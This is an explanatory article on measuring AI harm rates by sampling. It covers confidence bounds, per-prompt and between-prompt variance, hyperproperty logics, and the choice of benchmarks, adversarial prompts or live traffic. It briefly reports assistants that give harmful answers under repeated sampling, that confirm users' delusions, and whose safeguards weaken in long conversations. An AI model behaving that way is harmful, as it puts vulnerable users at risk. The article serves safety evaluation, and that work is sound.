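# Testing average harm rates and other set-level properties of AI behaviour by sampling

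## What a set-level property is and how sampling tests it

A set-level property is a requirement that holds or fails for all of a system's behaviours taken together. Service contracts have long contained such requirements, for example an average response time or a percentage of uptime. For AI systems, a typical case is the harm rate, the probability that a conversation, reply or other chosen unit contains harm. To test a harm rate, an evaluator samples the system's outputs, has a person or a model label each one as harmful or not, and infers the system's overall harm rate from the count.

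A rule for a chat assistant might forbid harmful replies, or it might allow them in at most 1 in 1,000 conversations. A single harmful reply breaks the first rule but doesn't show whether the assistant breaks the second, which allows some. Hillel Wayne's *Hypermodeling Hyperproperties*, an essay on software specification, draws the same contrast with response times. One slow response refutes a claim about the maximum, but can be dismissed as an outlier if the claim is about the average. Computer scientists call the record of one run of a system a trace, and a requirement on the whole set of traces a hyperproperty, a term from Clarkson and Schneider's *Hyperproperties* (2009).

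Suppose an assistant handles 1 million conversations a month and its operator has promised a harm rate of at most 0.1%. This limit permits 1,000 harmful conversations a month. A good model, with a true rate of 0.05%, would still produce about 500. Statistical methods can't determine whether 1,000 is tolerable, because that depends on what the harm is and who suffers it.

Even a very low harm rate can produce some harmful outputs when a model is used heavily. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model with a one-in-a-million chance of harm per query, which at a million queries a day produces one harmful output a day on average. With the same chance per conversation, the example assistant would produce about one harmful conversation a month, even though its harm rate would be a thousandth of its limit. A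 journalist who finds one harmful conversation has therefore found a real harm, but almost no evidence about whether the operator kept its promise.

### From a sample to a rate

Judging a whole from a random sample is an old industrial practice. According to *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, a page in the handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US military first applied it to bullets in the Second World War. Testing a bullet destroys it, so the military could not test them all, but testing none risked failures in battle. Reading a conversation does not destroy it, but sampling is still useful because careful reading takes a lot of time and future conversations do not exist yet.

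The target population is the distribution of units about which the operator makes the claim, here all the conversations that real users have with the assistant in a month. The sample is the set of units that somebody examines. A sample from a different distribution estimates a different quantity. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), for instance, an updated GPT-5 model complied with the company's standards in 92% of more than 1,000 difficult mental-health conversations. The other 8% is not an estimate of ChatGPT's harm rate, because OpenAI selected cases that were likely to go wrong. OpenAI itself warned that the error rates do not represent average traffic. NIST's report AI 800-3 makes a related distinction between accuracy on the questions in a benchmark and accuracy across the wider universe of similar questions.

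The unit is whatever the evaluator counts once, and the choice of unit can change whether a system passes. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week, but only 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. These figures measure distress among users, not harmful replies, but a harm rate can depend on the unit in the same way. If the limit were 0.05%, a system with these rates would pass when the evaluator counts messages but fail when the evaluator counts users. In the running example, the unit is the conversation, so a conversation with ten harmful replies counts once.

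The simplest calculations also need independent draws, meaning that one sampled unit's result carries no information about the next. Picking 2,000 conversations at random from the month's log comes close to this, but picking 200 users and reading ten conversations from each does not, because one person's conversations tend to resemble each other. Ignoring such dependence can make an estimate look much more precise than it is. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that correcting for it roughly tripled the standard error (the usual measure of how far an estimate varies from sample to sample) on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage.

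If the draws are independent and each has the same probability *p* of being harmful, the number *X* of harmful units among *n* follows the binomial distribution:

$$P(X=k)=\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

Suppose the evaluator draws 2,000 conversations and finds 3 harmful ones. The point estimate, or best guess at the true rate, is 3/2,000, or 0.15%. That is above the limit, but it is weak evidence that the assistant broke the limit. A system exactly at the limit produces 2 harmful conversations in 2,000 on average, and by the formula it produces 3 or more in 32% of such samples. Even the good model does so in 8% of them.

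They are no evidence that it kept the limit either. To see how high the true rate might be, one looks for the value of *p* at which a count of 3 or fewer would turn up only 5% of the time:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{3}\binom{2000}{k}p^k(1-p)^{2000-k}=0.05$$

The solution is about 0.39%, which is the 95% upper confidence bound. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) applies this method, named after Clopper and Pearson, to repeated outputs from a single prompt. The paper uses a two-sided version, which splits the 5% between a lower and an upper bound and here gives an interval from 0.03% to 0.44%. The 95% means that if many evaluators each drew a fresh sample and computed a bound this way, at least 95% of the bounds would lie above the true rate. It does not mean that this particular assistant's true rate has a 95% chance of being below 0.39%.

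A common shortcut calculates the interval as *p̂* ± 1.96 standard errors, where *p̂* is the point estimate and the standard error is the square root of *p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*. Miller recommends it for evaluations with many questions. Here it gives an interval from −0.02% to 0.32%, even though a rate can't be negative. The shortcut assumes that estimates follow a bell curve, which fits poorly here because the sample, though large, contains only three harmful cases.

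A test must end in a decision, which can be wrong in two ways. False acceptance is passing a system whose true rate is above the limit, and false rejection is failing one whose true rate is acceptably below it. Industrial inspectors call the risks of these errors consumer risk and producer risk, respectively, and these older names are useful because they show who bears each error. Both terms appear in *Acceptance Sampling (glossary)*, an entry in SEBoK, a systems engineering reference work.

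The obvious rule is to pass the assistant if the sample rate is within the limit, which means at most 2 harmful conversations in 2,000. Under this rule, a system with a true rate of 0.2%, twice the limit, passes about 24% of the time, and the good model fails 8% of the time. If the operator instead accepts only a sample with no harmful conversations, the bad system passes less than 2% of the time, but the good model fails 63% of the time. Changing the threshold reduces one error only by increasing the other. To reduce both, the evaluator needs more conversations, and can calculate how many with sample-size formulas. Two thousand are too few to claim with 95% confidence that the rate is within the limit, because even a sample with no harmful conversations gives an upper bound of 0.15%, above the 0.1% limit.

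### Two sources of randomness

A language model writes by choosing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, at random, from a list of weighted candidates. The same prompt can therefore bring a harmless answer today and a harmful one tomorrow. So chance enters the harm rate twice, first in which prompt arrives and then in which output the model samples for it. Each prompt *c* has its own per-prompt harm probability *p*(*c*), the chance that a fresh output for that prompt is harmful. The harm rate is the average of *p*(*c*) over prompts in the proportions in which users send them. (For whole conversations, "prompt" has to stand for everything the user contributes, which is a simplification, since users react to what they read.)

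Angell and colleagues argue that safety evaluations have mostly studied the first kind of chance and neglected the second. They tested five small open models on 313 plainly harmful requests. With greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most likely next token, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%. A prompt can therefore look safe on one try and still have a probability of harm above zero. These figures are not harm rates for ordinary traffic, because every request asked for something harmful.

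Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how freely the model departs from its most likely token, reduces the second kind of chance, but Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that commercial services are not fully deterministic even at temperature 0. A more serious problem is that lowering the temperature changes the system being tested. Nazeri and colleagues sampled one model on one prompt at two temperatures and saw no harmful outputs at 0.7 but four harmful outputs at 1.0. If users get the model at 1.0, the test has to run at 1.0.

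For a yes-or-no label the two kinds of chance add up exactly. If *p* is the overall harm rate, then

$$p(1-p)=\mathrm{Var}[p(c)]+\mathrm{E}\big[p(c)(1-p(c))\big]$$

The left side is the total variance of one label. The first term on the right is the variation between prompts, and the second is the variation between answers to the same prompt. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls these data noise and prediction noise. Miller gives the same split and shows that sampling *K* answers to every prompt divides the prediction noise by *K* but leaves the data noise unchanged. An evaluator who samples ten answers to each of 200 prompts has 2,000 labels, but may know little more about the month's traffic than they would with 200 labels.

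The more harm rates differ between prompts, the less repeated answers to the same prompt improve an estimate of the overall rate. These differences can be enormous. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful request 25 times without trying to trick the model being tested. For one request, about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated harm probability was below one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. When prompts differ this much, a new prompt usually improves the estimate more than another answer to an old one.

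### What an average conceals

Two hypothetical assistants each have a harm rate of 0.05% and 100,000 users, who each hold ten conversations a month. In the first, every conversation carries the same risk. In the second, all the harm falls on 1,000 users, perhaps people in a mental-health crisis or speakers of a language in which the developer did little safety training.

| | Harm spread thinly | Harm concentrated |
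|---|---|---|
| Risk per conversation | 0.05% for everyone | 5% for 1,000 users, none for the rest |
| Harmful conversations a month | about 500 | about 500 |
| A user's chance of at least one in a month | 0.5% | 40% in the group, none outside it |
| Expected harmful conversations in a random 2,000 | 1 | 1 |

Both assistants stay well below the 0.1% limit. Counting the harmful conversations in a random sample cannot distinguish them, because the count follows the same binomial distribution for both. Breaking the sample down by group afterwards would not help much, since only about 20 of the 2,000 conversations would come from the users at risk. An evaluator who suspects that a group is at risk has to sample that group deliberately.

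Real traffic looks more like the second assistant. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai from one week in December 2025, looking for exchanges with the potential to disempower the user, for example by confirming a delusion. Severe potential to distort the user's sense of reality appeared in 0.076% of conversations. As a harm rate, that would meet the example's limit, but the researchers calculate that at 100 million conversations a day it would mean about 76,000 such conversations daily.

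The overall figure gives little information about where the problem lies. Sharma and colleagues found disempowerment potential in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those on health and wellness, and under 1% of those on software development. These rates count both moderate and severe cases of all three kinds of distortion in the study, so the 8% can't be compared with the 0.076%, which uses a stricter definition. Software development made up about 40% of the traffic, which lowered the average. If an assistant's users did more programming, its average would improve even if it became no safer for people asking about their marriages.

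Harm can also concentrate in long conversations. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledges that the company's safeguards work more reliably in short, common exchanges and can weaken as a conversation grows. If most conversations are short, failures in the long ones will barely change the average over all of them.

### The order of the work

More sampling does not fix this, because both assistants in the table satisfy the criterion. To rule out the second one, the operator has to change the criterion, for instance by setting a separate limit for each group. The operator therefore needs to state the criterion first, specifying the unit, the target population, the limit or limits, and how often each of the two errors is tolerable. The evaluator then chooses how to draw the sample and how to judge each output. Next, before the main round of sampling, the evaluator calculates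 the sample size, which has to account for dependence between sampled units and mistakes by the judge. The decision comes last and should follow a rule that the evaluator wrote down before seeing any labels. If an operator sees 3 harmful conversations in 2,000, dislikes the result and orders another 2,000, the calculated error rates no longer apply.

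## Stating the criterion formally

Before sampling, the example assistant's operator has to turn the promise of a harm rate of at most 0.1% into a statement that is either true or false of the system. The theory of hyperproperties, which grew out of computer security, offers a notation for this and results about what kind of evidence can settle each type of requirement.

### Traces and sets of traces

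In Clarkson and Schneider's framework, a trace is a sequence of states, and a system is the set of all traces it can produce. Traces are infinite by convention, so if a run ends, its last state repeats forever. For the chat assistant, a state could be the transcript so far, and a trace would be one conversation growing message by message until it stops.

A trace property is a set of traces, namely the acceptable ones. A system *T* satisfies a trace property *P* if all of its traces are in *P*:

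$$T\models P\iff T\subseteq P$$

One of Clarkson and Schneider's examples of a trace property is a ban on writing to the network after reading from a file. For the assistant, "no conversation contains harm" is also a trace property, because an inspector can check each conversation separately.

A hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces, which amounts to a list of acceptable systems. A system satisfies a hyperproperty *H* if it is on the list:

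$$T\models H\iff T\in H$$

Every trace property *P* has an equivalent hyperproperty, the set of all subsets of *P*, but many hyperproperties have no equivalent trace property. The classic example is noninterference, a security policy that requires that commands from users with access to secrets don't affect what other users see. Nobody can judge this from one run, because a run is acceptable only if the system also has a matching run without the secret commands. Averages are similar, since whether one slow response is acceptable depends on how fast the others are.

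### A bound on each run or across all runs

Clarkson and Schneider take three statistics from service contracts. Mean response time is the average delay between a request and its response, time service factor is the percentage of requests the system handles within a set time, and percentage uptime is the percentage of time the system is available. A contract can apply each statistic to every run separately or to all runs together. Requiring a mean response time of at most one second is a trace property if every run must meet the limit, but it is a hyperproperty and not a trace property if the mean is taken across all runs. Bonakdarpour, Prabhakar and Sánchez, in *Model Checking Timed Hyperproperties in Discrete-time Systems*, classify mean response time and percentage uptime across all runs the same way.

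Suppose a server runs 100 times and handles ten requests in each run. In 99 runs every response takes half a second, and in the remaining run every response takes ten seconds. The slow run breaks the bound on each run, so the system fails that version of the criterion. But the mean across all 1,000 requests is 0.595 seconds, so the system easily passes the version that bounds the overall mean.

The same choice can greatly change a harm criterion. "At most 1% of all replies are harmful" allows some harm. "At most 1% of the replies in each conversation are harmful" forbids any harm in a conversation with fewer than 100 replies, because a single harmful reply would exceed 1%. In a conversation of 20 replies, for example, it would be 5%.

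Clarkson and Schneider write the version across all runs as

$$RT=\Big\{T\;\Big|\;\mathrm{mean}\Big(\bigcup_{t\in T}\mathrm{respTimes}(t)\Big)\le 1\Big\}$$

where respTimes(*t*) is the set of response times in trace *t*. The acceptable systems are the ones whose pooled response times have a mean of at most one second.

### Why no list of bad outputs refutes an average

A safety property forbids a bad event that an observer can detect in finite time and that nothing later can undo. A total ban on harmful replies is a safety property, and one harmful reply violates it permanently. A liveness property requires a good event that always remains possible, such as an eventual response to every request.

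Clarkson and Schneider extend both ideas from single traces to sets of traces. They define an observation *M* as a finite set of finite traces, like a log of runs that may still be going on. A system *T* extends *M*, written *M* ≤ *T*, if every trace in *M* is the beginning of some trace in *T*. A hyperproperty is hypersafety if, for every system that violates it, there is some observation of that system that no satisfying system extends. It is hyperliveness if every observation, however bad, extends to some system that satisfies it:

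$$\forall M\;\exists T:\; M\le T\ \text{ and }\ T\in H$$

They show that the bound on mean response time is hyperliveness. Suppose a log contains ten requests that each took 60 seconds. If the system that produced it also answered 1,180 other requests in half a second each, its mean response time would be (600 + 590)/1,190, which is exactly one second. The log is therefore consistent with the one-second bound, even though every response in it took 60 times that long. The same is true of a log with slower responses, because enough quick responses outside the log could still bring the mean down to one second.

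The argument carries over to harm rates. If a log contains *k* harmful conversations among *n*, and the limit is *L*, then adding *m* harmless conversations brings the rate within the limit as soon as

$$m\ge\frac{k}{L}-n$$

In the example, 3 of 2,000 conversations were harmful and the limit is 0.1%, so 1,000 more harmless conversations would bring the rate down to the limit. If all 2,000 had been harmful, it would take 1,998,000. No finite set of harmful outputs can therefore logically refute the claim that the system's average is within the limit. A finite set of harmless outputs cannot prove the claim either, because adding enough harmful conversations would always push the rate above the limit.

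The argument only works if there is room for more conversations. If the promise covers exactly 1 million conversations in a month that is already over, 1,001 harmful ones are enough to refute it. In Clarkson and Schneider's terms, the criterion is then a *k*-safety hyperproperty with *k* = 1,001, meaning that any violation can be demonstrated with at most 1,001 traces. They prove that checking a *k*-safety hyperproperty is equivalent to checking an ordinary safety property on *k* copies of the system running side by side. That is useful for security policies that compare two runs, but not for 1,001 copies of a chat assistant. Direct counting would also be slow. If 2,000 of the million conversations were harmful, twice the limit, an inspector reading them in random order would need about 500,000 to find 1,001 harmful ones.

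Many real contracts would mix the two kinds of requirement. An operator might ban weapon-making instructions entirely and limit all other harm to 0.1% of conversations. Clarkson and Schneider prove that every hyperproperty is the intersection of a hypersafety part and a hyperliveness part, and the two clauses here show that split. A single set of weapon instructions is enough to show that the first clause has been broken, but checking the second requires statistics.

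### Diverting easy traffic

If no conversation in a set contains harm, the same is true of any subset. Software engineers rely on this when they refine a design by removing some of its possible behaviours. Clarkson and Schneider prove that hypersafety requirements also survive such removals. A limit on the average harm rate may not, because removing harmless conversations can raise the average.

Suppose 700 of the assistant's 1 million monthly conversations are harmful, a rate of 0.07%. To save money, the operator sends 400,000 simple requests, none of which led to harm, to a smaller model. The original assistant treats its remaining users exactly as it did before, but it now has 700 harmful conversations among 600,000, a rate of 0.117%, which breaches its limit.

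The reverse is more worrying, because an operator could bring a failing assistant within the limit by sending it more easy requests. The criterion must therefore specify the target population, for example all conversations with any of the operator's models. If it covers only one model, an earlier pass is no longer good evidence after that model's traffic changes substantially.

### From a set to a probability

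The formula for mean response time contains no probabilities. Read literally, it doesn't count repeated values either, because a set contains each value only once. If 999 responses take half a second and one takes ten seconds, the set of response times is {0.5, 10}, with a mean of 5.25 seconds. Applied to harm labels of 0 and 1, the formula could only give 0, ½ or 1. Counting repeats would fix the arithmetic for a finite log. But a system is a set of possible traces, and each would still count once, however often users produce it. Clarkson and Schneider note that the mean of an infinite set needs a definition and sometimes doesn't exist, but they leave the definition out. These gaps matter little for their classification of requirements, but a harm rate has to weight each trace by its probability.

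A probability measure *μ* supplies them. It gives every (suitably well-behaved) set of traces the probability that a random run falls into it. Clarkson and Schneider use a method by O'Neill and colleagues that builds the measure from the probabilities of moving from each state to the next. They mention that one can also put a distribution on the starting states. For the assistant, the measure combines both sources of randomness, the users' prompts and the model's sampling. The harm rate is then

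$$p=\int h(t)\,d\mu(t)$$

where *h*(*t*) is 1 if conversation *t* contains harm and 0 if it does not.

With a measure, a finite sample can provide evidence against a claimed average. If all 2,000 sampled conversations were harmful, a true rate of 0.1% would still be logically possible, but the chance of such a sample would be 0.001 to the power of 2,000, or 1 in 10^6000. A more realistic rule is to declare a breach if at least 6 of the 2,000 are harmful. A system exactly at the 0.1% limit produces 6 or more in 1.7% of samples, and a system below the limit does so less often. The rule can therefore refute the promise, with at most a 1.7% chance of declaring a breach when the system is within the limit. This figure assumes independent draws from *μ*.

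### Logics for probabilities across runs

Computer scientists have designed formal languages for stating hyperproperties so that software can check them. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) is a survey centred on HyperLTL, a logic from 2014 that adds "for every trace" and "for some trace" to linear temporal logic, where a trace is the record of one run. A HyperLTL formula can require that any two runs with the same public input also have the same public output, but it cannot require that 99.9% of runs meet a condition.

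HyperPCTL, from 2018, added probabilities. Wang, Nalluri and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Model Checking for Hyperproperties*, objected that it could not refer to runs explicitly or put one temporal operator inside another, and proposed an extension called HyperPCTL*. In their notation, the example's criterion is

$$\mathbb{P}^{\pi}(\Diamond\,\mathrm{harm}^{\pi})\le 0.001$$

which means that a random run *π* has a probability of at most 0.001 of containing harm at some point.

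One way to check such a formula is to compute the probabilities exactly from a full model of the system, but this works only for small systems. Statistical model checking instead draws runs at random and treats the formula as a hypothesis to test. Das and Prabhakar (2022), in *Bayesian Statistical Model Checking for Multi-agent Systems using HyperPCTL*, name its two possible errors, which are the same as false rejection and false acceptance in industrial inspection. They describe an earlier test, introduced with the logic HyperPSTL, that uses Clopper-Pearson intervals, the method that gave the upper bound of 0.39% for the example assistant. Wang and colleagues replaced the intervals with a test that examines the evidence as runs come in. It needs fewer runs but assumes that the true probability is not too close to the limit. Das and Prabhakar's Bayesian test drops this assumption for simple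 formulas, and it needed fewer runs than Wang and colleagues' method in simulations of robots moving on a grid, but the user must specify in advance how plausible each possible probability is.

All of these tests give a yes-or-no result, but an operator usually also wants to know the rate. *Reasoning about Quality in Hyperproperties* (Graepler, Monmege and Talbot, 2025) presents a logic in which a formula can take any value between 0 and 1. "For every trace" becomes the lowest value over all traces, and "for some trace" becomes the highest. This logic is suitable for worst cases, but it can't express a harm rate because it has no average over traces.

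### Quantitative Hyper-Logic

A logic from August 2026 has both averages and extremes. Ahmadian and Torfah (2026), in *Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties*, call it Quantitative Hyper-Logic. At the core of each formula is a scoring function, which assigns a number to one or more traces. Three operators then combine the scores across the system:

- E gives the average over random traces.
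- MAX gives the highest value over the traces that can occur.
- MIN gives the lowest value over the traces that can occur.

Each operator can carry a condition *ψ* that limits which traces it covers. If *S* is the set of traces that meet the condition, the logic uses the ordinary conditional probability

$$\mu_\psi(A)=\frac{\mu(A\cap S)}{\mu(S)}$$

Writing ⟦Φ⟧ for the value of a formula Φ, and *π* ↦ *t* for putting the actual trace *t* in the place of the variable *π*, the operators have these definitions:

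$$[\![\mathbb{E}\,\pi_{\sim\psi}.\,\Phi]\!]=\int[\![\Phi]\!]_{\pi\mapsto t}\;d\mu_\psi(t)$$

$$[\![\mathrm{MAX}\,\pi_{\sim\psi}.\,\Phi]\!]=\sup_{t\,\in\,\mathrm{supp}(\mu_\psi)}[\![\Phi]\!]_{\pi\mapsto t}$$

The supremum (sup) is the highest score, or the value the scores approach if none reaches it. The support (supp) contains the traces that have some chance of occurring. MIN is defined the same way, but with the lowest value. Formulas can also contain sums, differences and absolute values. A formula produces a number, which is then compared with a limit outside the logic.

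Ahmadian and Torfah's main example is guessing passwords:

$$\mathrm{MAX}\,\pi_1\;\mathbb{E}\,\pi_2.\;\mathrm{authSuccess}(\pi_1,\pi_2)$$

Trace *π*₁ provides an attacker's guess, trace *π*₂ provides a random user's password, and the score is 1 if the two match. E gives the chance that a particular guess is right, and MAX gives the highest such chance over all guesses. In a simulation with 10,000 possible passwords, Ahmadian and Torfah's tool estimated this maximum at 0.188, and the true value was 0.185.

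The tool's estimate, written *v̂*, comes with a guarantee that has two parameters. The user chooses a tolerance *ε* and an error probability *δ*, and the method aims to ensure that

$$\Pr\big(|\hat v-[\![\Phi]\!]|\le\varepsilon\big)\ge 1-\delta$$

With *δ* = 0.05, the estimate falls within *ε* of the true value in at least 95% of repetitions. Suppose the operator sets *ε* to 0.02 percentage points. An estimate of 0.07% then gives a range from 0.05% to 0.09%, which supports the claim that the harm rate is at most 0.1%. An estimate of 0.09% gives a range from 0.07% to 0.11%, which is inconclusive because it includes rates above 0.1%.

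### Four criteria as formulas

The average harm rate needs only one operator:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\pi.\;\mathrm{harm}(\pi)\le 0.001$$

Read aloud, this is "the expected harm label of a random conversation is at most 0.001". To use the formula, the operator has to decide that *π* is a conversation, that *μ* is a month of real traffic, and that harm(*π*) is 1 for a conversation with any harmful reply and 0 otherwise. A severity score from 0 to 10 would fit the same formula, but the limit would then apply to average severity. If the operator wants to limit the share of harmful replies while still sampling whole conversations, the formula becomes

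$$\mathbb{E}\,\pi.\;\big(\mathrm{harmfulReplies}(\pi)-0.001\cdot\mathrm{replies}(\pi)\big)\le 0$$

or "the expected number of harmful replies is at most a thousandth of the expected number of replies". This version gives long conversations more weight.

For the worst prompt, MAX comes first and E second, as in the password example:

$$\mathrm{MAX}\,\pi_1\;\mathbb{E}\,\pi_{2\sim\mathrm{samePrompt}(\pi_1,\pi_2)}.\;\mathrm{harm}(\pi_2)\le\lambda$$

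This means that for any prompt a user might send, a fresh conversation starting with that prompt has a probability of at most *λ* of containing harm. The left side is the highest per-prompt harm probability. The operator now has to define when two prompts are the same, for instance whether its hidden instructions count as part of the prompt. The distribution matters much less than before, because MAX does not depend on how often people send a prompt, as long as somebody might. A strange prompt that arrives once in ten years can decide the result. Setting *λ* to 0.001 would therefore be far stricter than the original promise.

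A limit on the difference between two groups of users, *A* and *B*, uses two averages with conditions:

$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}\,\pi_{1\sim A(\pi_1)}.\,\mathrm{harm}(\pi_1)\;-\;\mathbb{E}\,\pi_{2\sim B(\pi_2)}.\,\mathrm{harm}(\pi_2)\Big|\le d$$

This formula requires the harm rates in group *A* and group *B* to differ by at most *d*. The trace now has to record the user's group, so an evaluator who can't see users' language or age can't compare groups by language or age. Group membership also has to restrict the population over which each rate is calculated, because an "if" inside the scoring function would not have the same effect. If group *B* has 1% of the conversations and 5% of those are harmful, the sentence "if the user is in *B*, the conversation is harmless" is true of 99.95% of all conversations. Two equally dangerous groups have a difference of zero, so the operator also needs a limit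 on the average harm rate. Ahmadian and Torfah use a formula of this form to look for a timing leak in a chat server's login procedure. They tolerated a difference of at most 0.01 between two secret keys in the probability of finishing within 50 steps, and found a difference of about 0.17.

Uptime looks almost the same as the harm rate, but the trace is much longer:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\pi.\;\mathrm{up}(\pi)\ge 0.999$$

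This formula requires the expected share of a month in which the service is up to be at least 99.9%. *π* is a month of operation, *μ* is a distribution over possible months, and up(*π*) is the fraction of the month the service is up, instead of a yes-or-no label. The operator has to say whether a service counts as up if it responds very slowly or only with error messages. Replacing E with MIN would require every possible month to reach 99.9%, which is Clarkson and Schneider's bound on each run. A customer who suffers a two-day outage would probably prefer the MIN version, since good performance in other months does not help them.

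### Why averages are easier to check than maxima

If scores lie between 0 and 1, a rare trace can't change an average by more than its own probability. The evaluator can therefore use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate in advance how many samples are enough, given *ε*, *δ* and the range of the scores, whatever the distribution. This holds for any formula whose only operator is E.

A rare prompt can greatly change the maximum chance of harm while barely affecting the average. Suppose one request in a billion uses a prompt with a 90% chance of harm. That prompt adds less than one in a billion to the average, but it makes the maximum at least 90%. An evaluator who samples a million prompts will almost certainly miss it. No number of samples can bound the maximum without an assumption about the unsampled prompts.

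Ahmadian and Torfah take their assumption from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with the largest values in a distribution. Their tool keeps the scores above a high threshold *u*, for example the top 5%, and measures how far each one exceeds it. It then fits a curve called a generalized Pareto distribution to these excesses. The curve has a scale *σ* and a shape *ξ*, and if *ξ* is negative it ends at a finite point, which becomes the estimate of the maximum:

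$$\hat v_{\mathrm{MAX}}=u-\frac{\sigma}{\xi}$$

With a threshold of 2%, a scale of 1% and a shape of −0.25, the estimate is 6%, even if the worst prompt in the sample reached only 5%. The number of samples needed isn't known in advance, so the tool keeps drawing them until the estimated error is small enough.

The assumption is that scores beyond the sample continue the pattern of the high scores within it. That may be reasonable for the power consumption of a chip, another of Ahmadian and Torfah's examples. It is harder to believe for prompts, because a few jailbreaks (prompts written to defeat a model's safety training) might have scores very unlike those of ordinary traffic. The error calculation also uses approximations that become accurate only as the sample grows. The guarantee for MAX is therefore weaker than the one for E, although both are written with the same symbols.

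The curve fitting fails if the scores can only be 0 or 1, because every excess is then identical. The tool then reports a maximum of 1 as soon as it finds a 1, and a maximum of 0 after a long enough run of zeros. A reported maximum of 0 means only that the probability of a 1 is likely below *ε*. In a test on a circuit design, Ahmadian and Torfah's tool drew 90,000 samples with a tolerance of 0.05 and reported that the circuit satisfied a security policy, but an exhaustive checker found a violation. Ahmadian and Torfah attribute the missed violation to the rarity of the violating runs.

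Putting one operator inside another multiplies the number of samples needed. For the worst prompt, the evaluator needs many fresh conversations for each sampled prompt, and the errors of these inner estimates add to the error of the outer one. The tool therefore divides *ε* equally among the operators and splits *δ* across the levels and the individual estimates. In the password example, this took 17 million simulated runs for a tolerance of 0.02, 20 times the assistant's entire limit of 0.001. Simulating a login takes little computation, and the runs finished in under two and a half minutes. Millions of conversations with a language model would take far more computation, and somebody would have to judge them.

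Conditions can also require many samples. The simplest method is to draw random traces and discard those that don't meet the condition, so a group with 1% of the traffic needs about 100 draws for each usable trace. This method would be impractical for the worst prompt, since most long prompts never occur twice. An evaluator with direct access to the model can instead send the same prompt repeatedly.

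### What the logic leaves out

Ahmadian and Torfah's method covers traces only up to a fixed length. If an evaluator cuts conversations off after 20 messages, the guarantee does not cover harm in later messages. This is a serious restriction for chat assistants, because OpenAI has admitted that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations.

The logic also can't place a probability inside a statement about time. An operator might want to require that, from the moment a user first mentions suicide, the chance of a harmful reply stays below 1%. To check this, an evaluator has to stop each conversation at the first mention, wherever it occurs, and sample new continuations from there. HyperPCTL* can express such requirements, but Ahmadian and Torfah left them out of their logic because they wanted a method for systems that an evaluator can run only from the beginning. With language models,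 an evaluator can often resend a transcript and ask for another reply. One could therefore collect conversations up to the first mention of suicide, treat each as a prompt and estimate the probability of harm from there.

### Whether a harm rate needs any of this

For the first of the four formulas, the binomial distribution is enough, and the logic improves neither the estimate nor the sample size. A harm rate is an expected value, and people were estimating expected values long before anyone defined a hyperproperty.

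The notation is more useful when a criterion relates conversations to each other, because small changes in wording can then produce very different requirements. For instance, one could swap the two operators in the formula for the worst prompt:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\pi_1\;\mathrm{MAX}\,\pi_{2\sim\mathrm{samePrompt}(\pi_1,\pi_2)}.\;\mathrm{harm}(\pi_2)$$

This is the share of prompts, weighted by how often users send them, for which a harmful conversation is possible at all. A language model that samples from its full vocabulary gives every possible reply a nonzero probability, so the share would be 100% for careful and careless models alike. In ordinary English, "how often can a prompt lead to harm?" could mean either version.

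The notation can also distinguish the two assistants that share a harm rate of 0.05%, one with the harm spread evenly and one with all of it falling on 1,000 users. Replacing samePrompt with sameUser in the formula for the worst prompt gives 0.05% for the first and 5% for the second, so a limit of 1% for each user would separate them. But each user has only ten conversations a month, far too few to measure a 5% rate for one person. If the operator can identify the group at risk, the formula for the difference between groups is more practical because it pools the group's 10,000 conversations.

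## Choosing what to sample

A harm rate belongs to a model and a distribution of inputs together, because it averages the per-prompt harm probabilities *p*(*c*) over the prompts that users send. Developers influence these probabilities through training, but users determine the mix of prompts. Suppose that 2% of the example assistant's conversations are on risky subjects such as drugs or self-harm, and that 2% of these contain harm. Among all other conversations, only 0.01% do. The overall rate is

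$$0.02\times 0.02+0.98\times 0.0001=0.000498$$

or about 0.05%, half the limit. If risky subjects grew to 5% of traffic, the same model would have a harm rate of 0.11% and break the operator's promise. An evaluator who tested only risky conversations would measure 2%, and one who tested only ordinary ones would measure 0.01%. Each figure is right for its own inputs.

### Four sources of inputs

Evaluators mostly take their inputs from benchmarks, adversarial prompts, old conversations or live traffic.

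| Source | Claim it supports | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed benchmark | The model's rate on these questions, or on questions like them | The questions may not resemble real use |
| Adversarial prompts | A harm is possible, and this kind of attack succeeds this often | The rate can be far from the rate in ordinary traffic |
| Replayed conversations | What a new model would probably do with recent traffic | Users can't react to the new model |
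| Live traffic | How often the released system produced harm in that period | The evidence comes after the harm |

Adversarial prompts are written or selected because they are likely to cause a failure. Failure rates on them can't even show which harms are most common in real use. Before releasing a model, OpenAI tests it on Challenging Prompts, which are real prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) compared the results with real ChatGPT traffic. On Challenging Prompts, GPT-5.4 produced disallowed violent content 16.9% of the time and disallowed sexual content 6.7% of the time. In real use, disallowed violent content appeared in 14 per 100,000 replies and disallowed sexual content in 110, making sexual content about eight times as common. Adversarial prompts are still necessary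 to test for harms too rare to appear in an ordinary sample.

Live traffic is the most direct evidence about the operator's promise, because it is the target population. Evaluators rarely have access to all of it, though. Williams and colleagues could use only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They also left out Enterprise accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. If people discuss riskier matters in temporary chats, a sample without those chats underestimates the harm rate.

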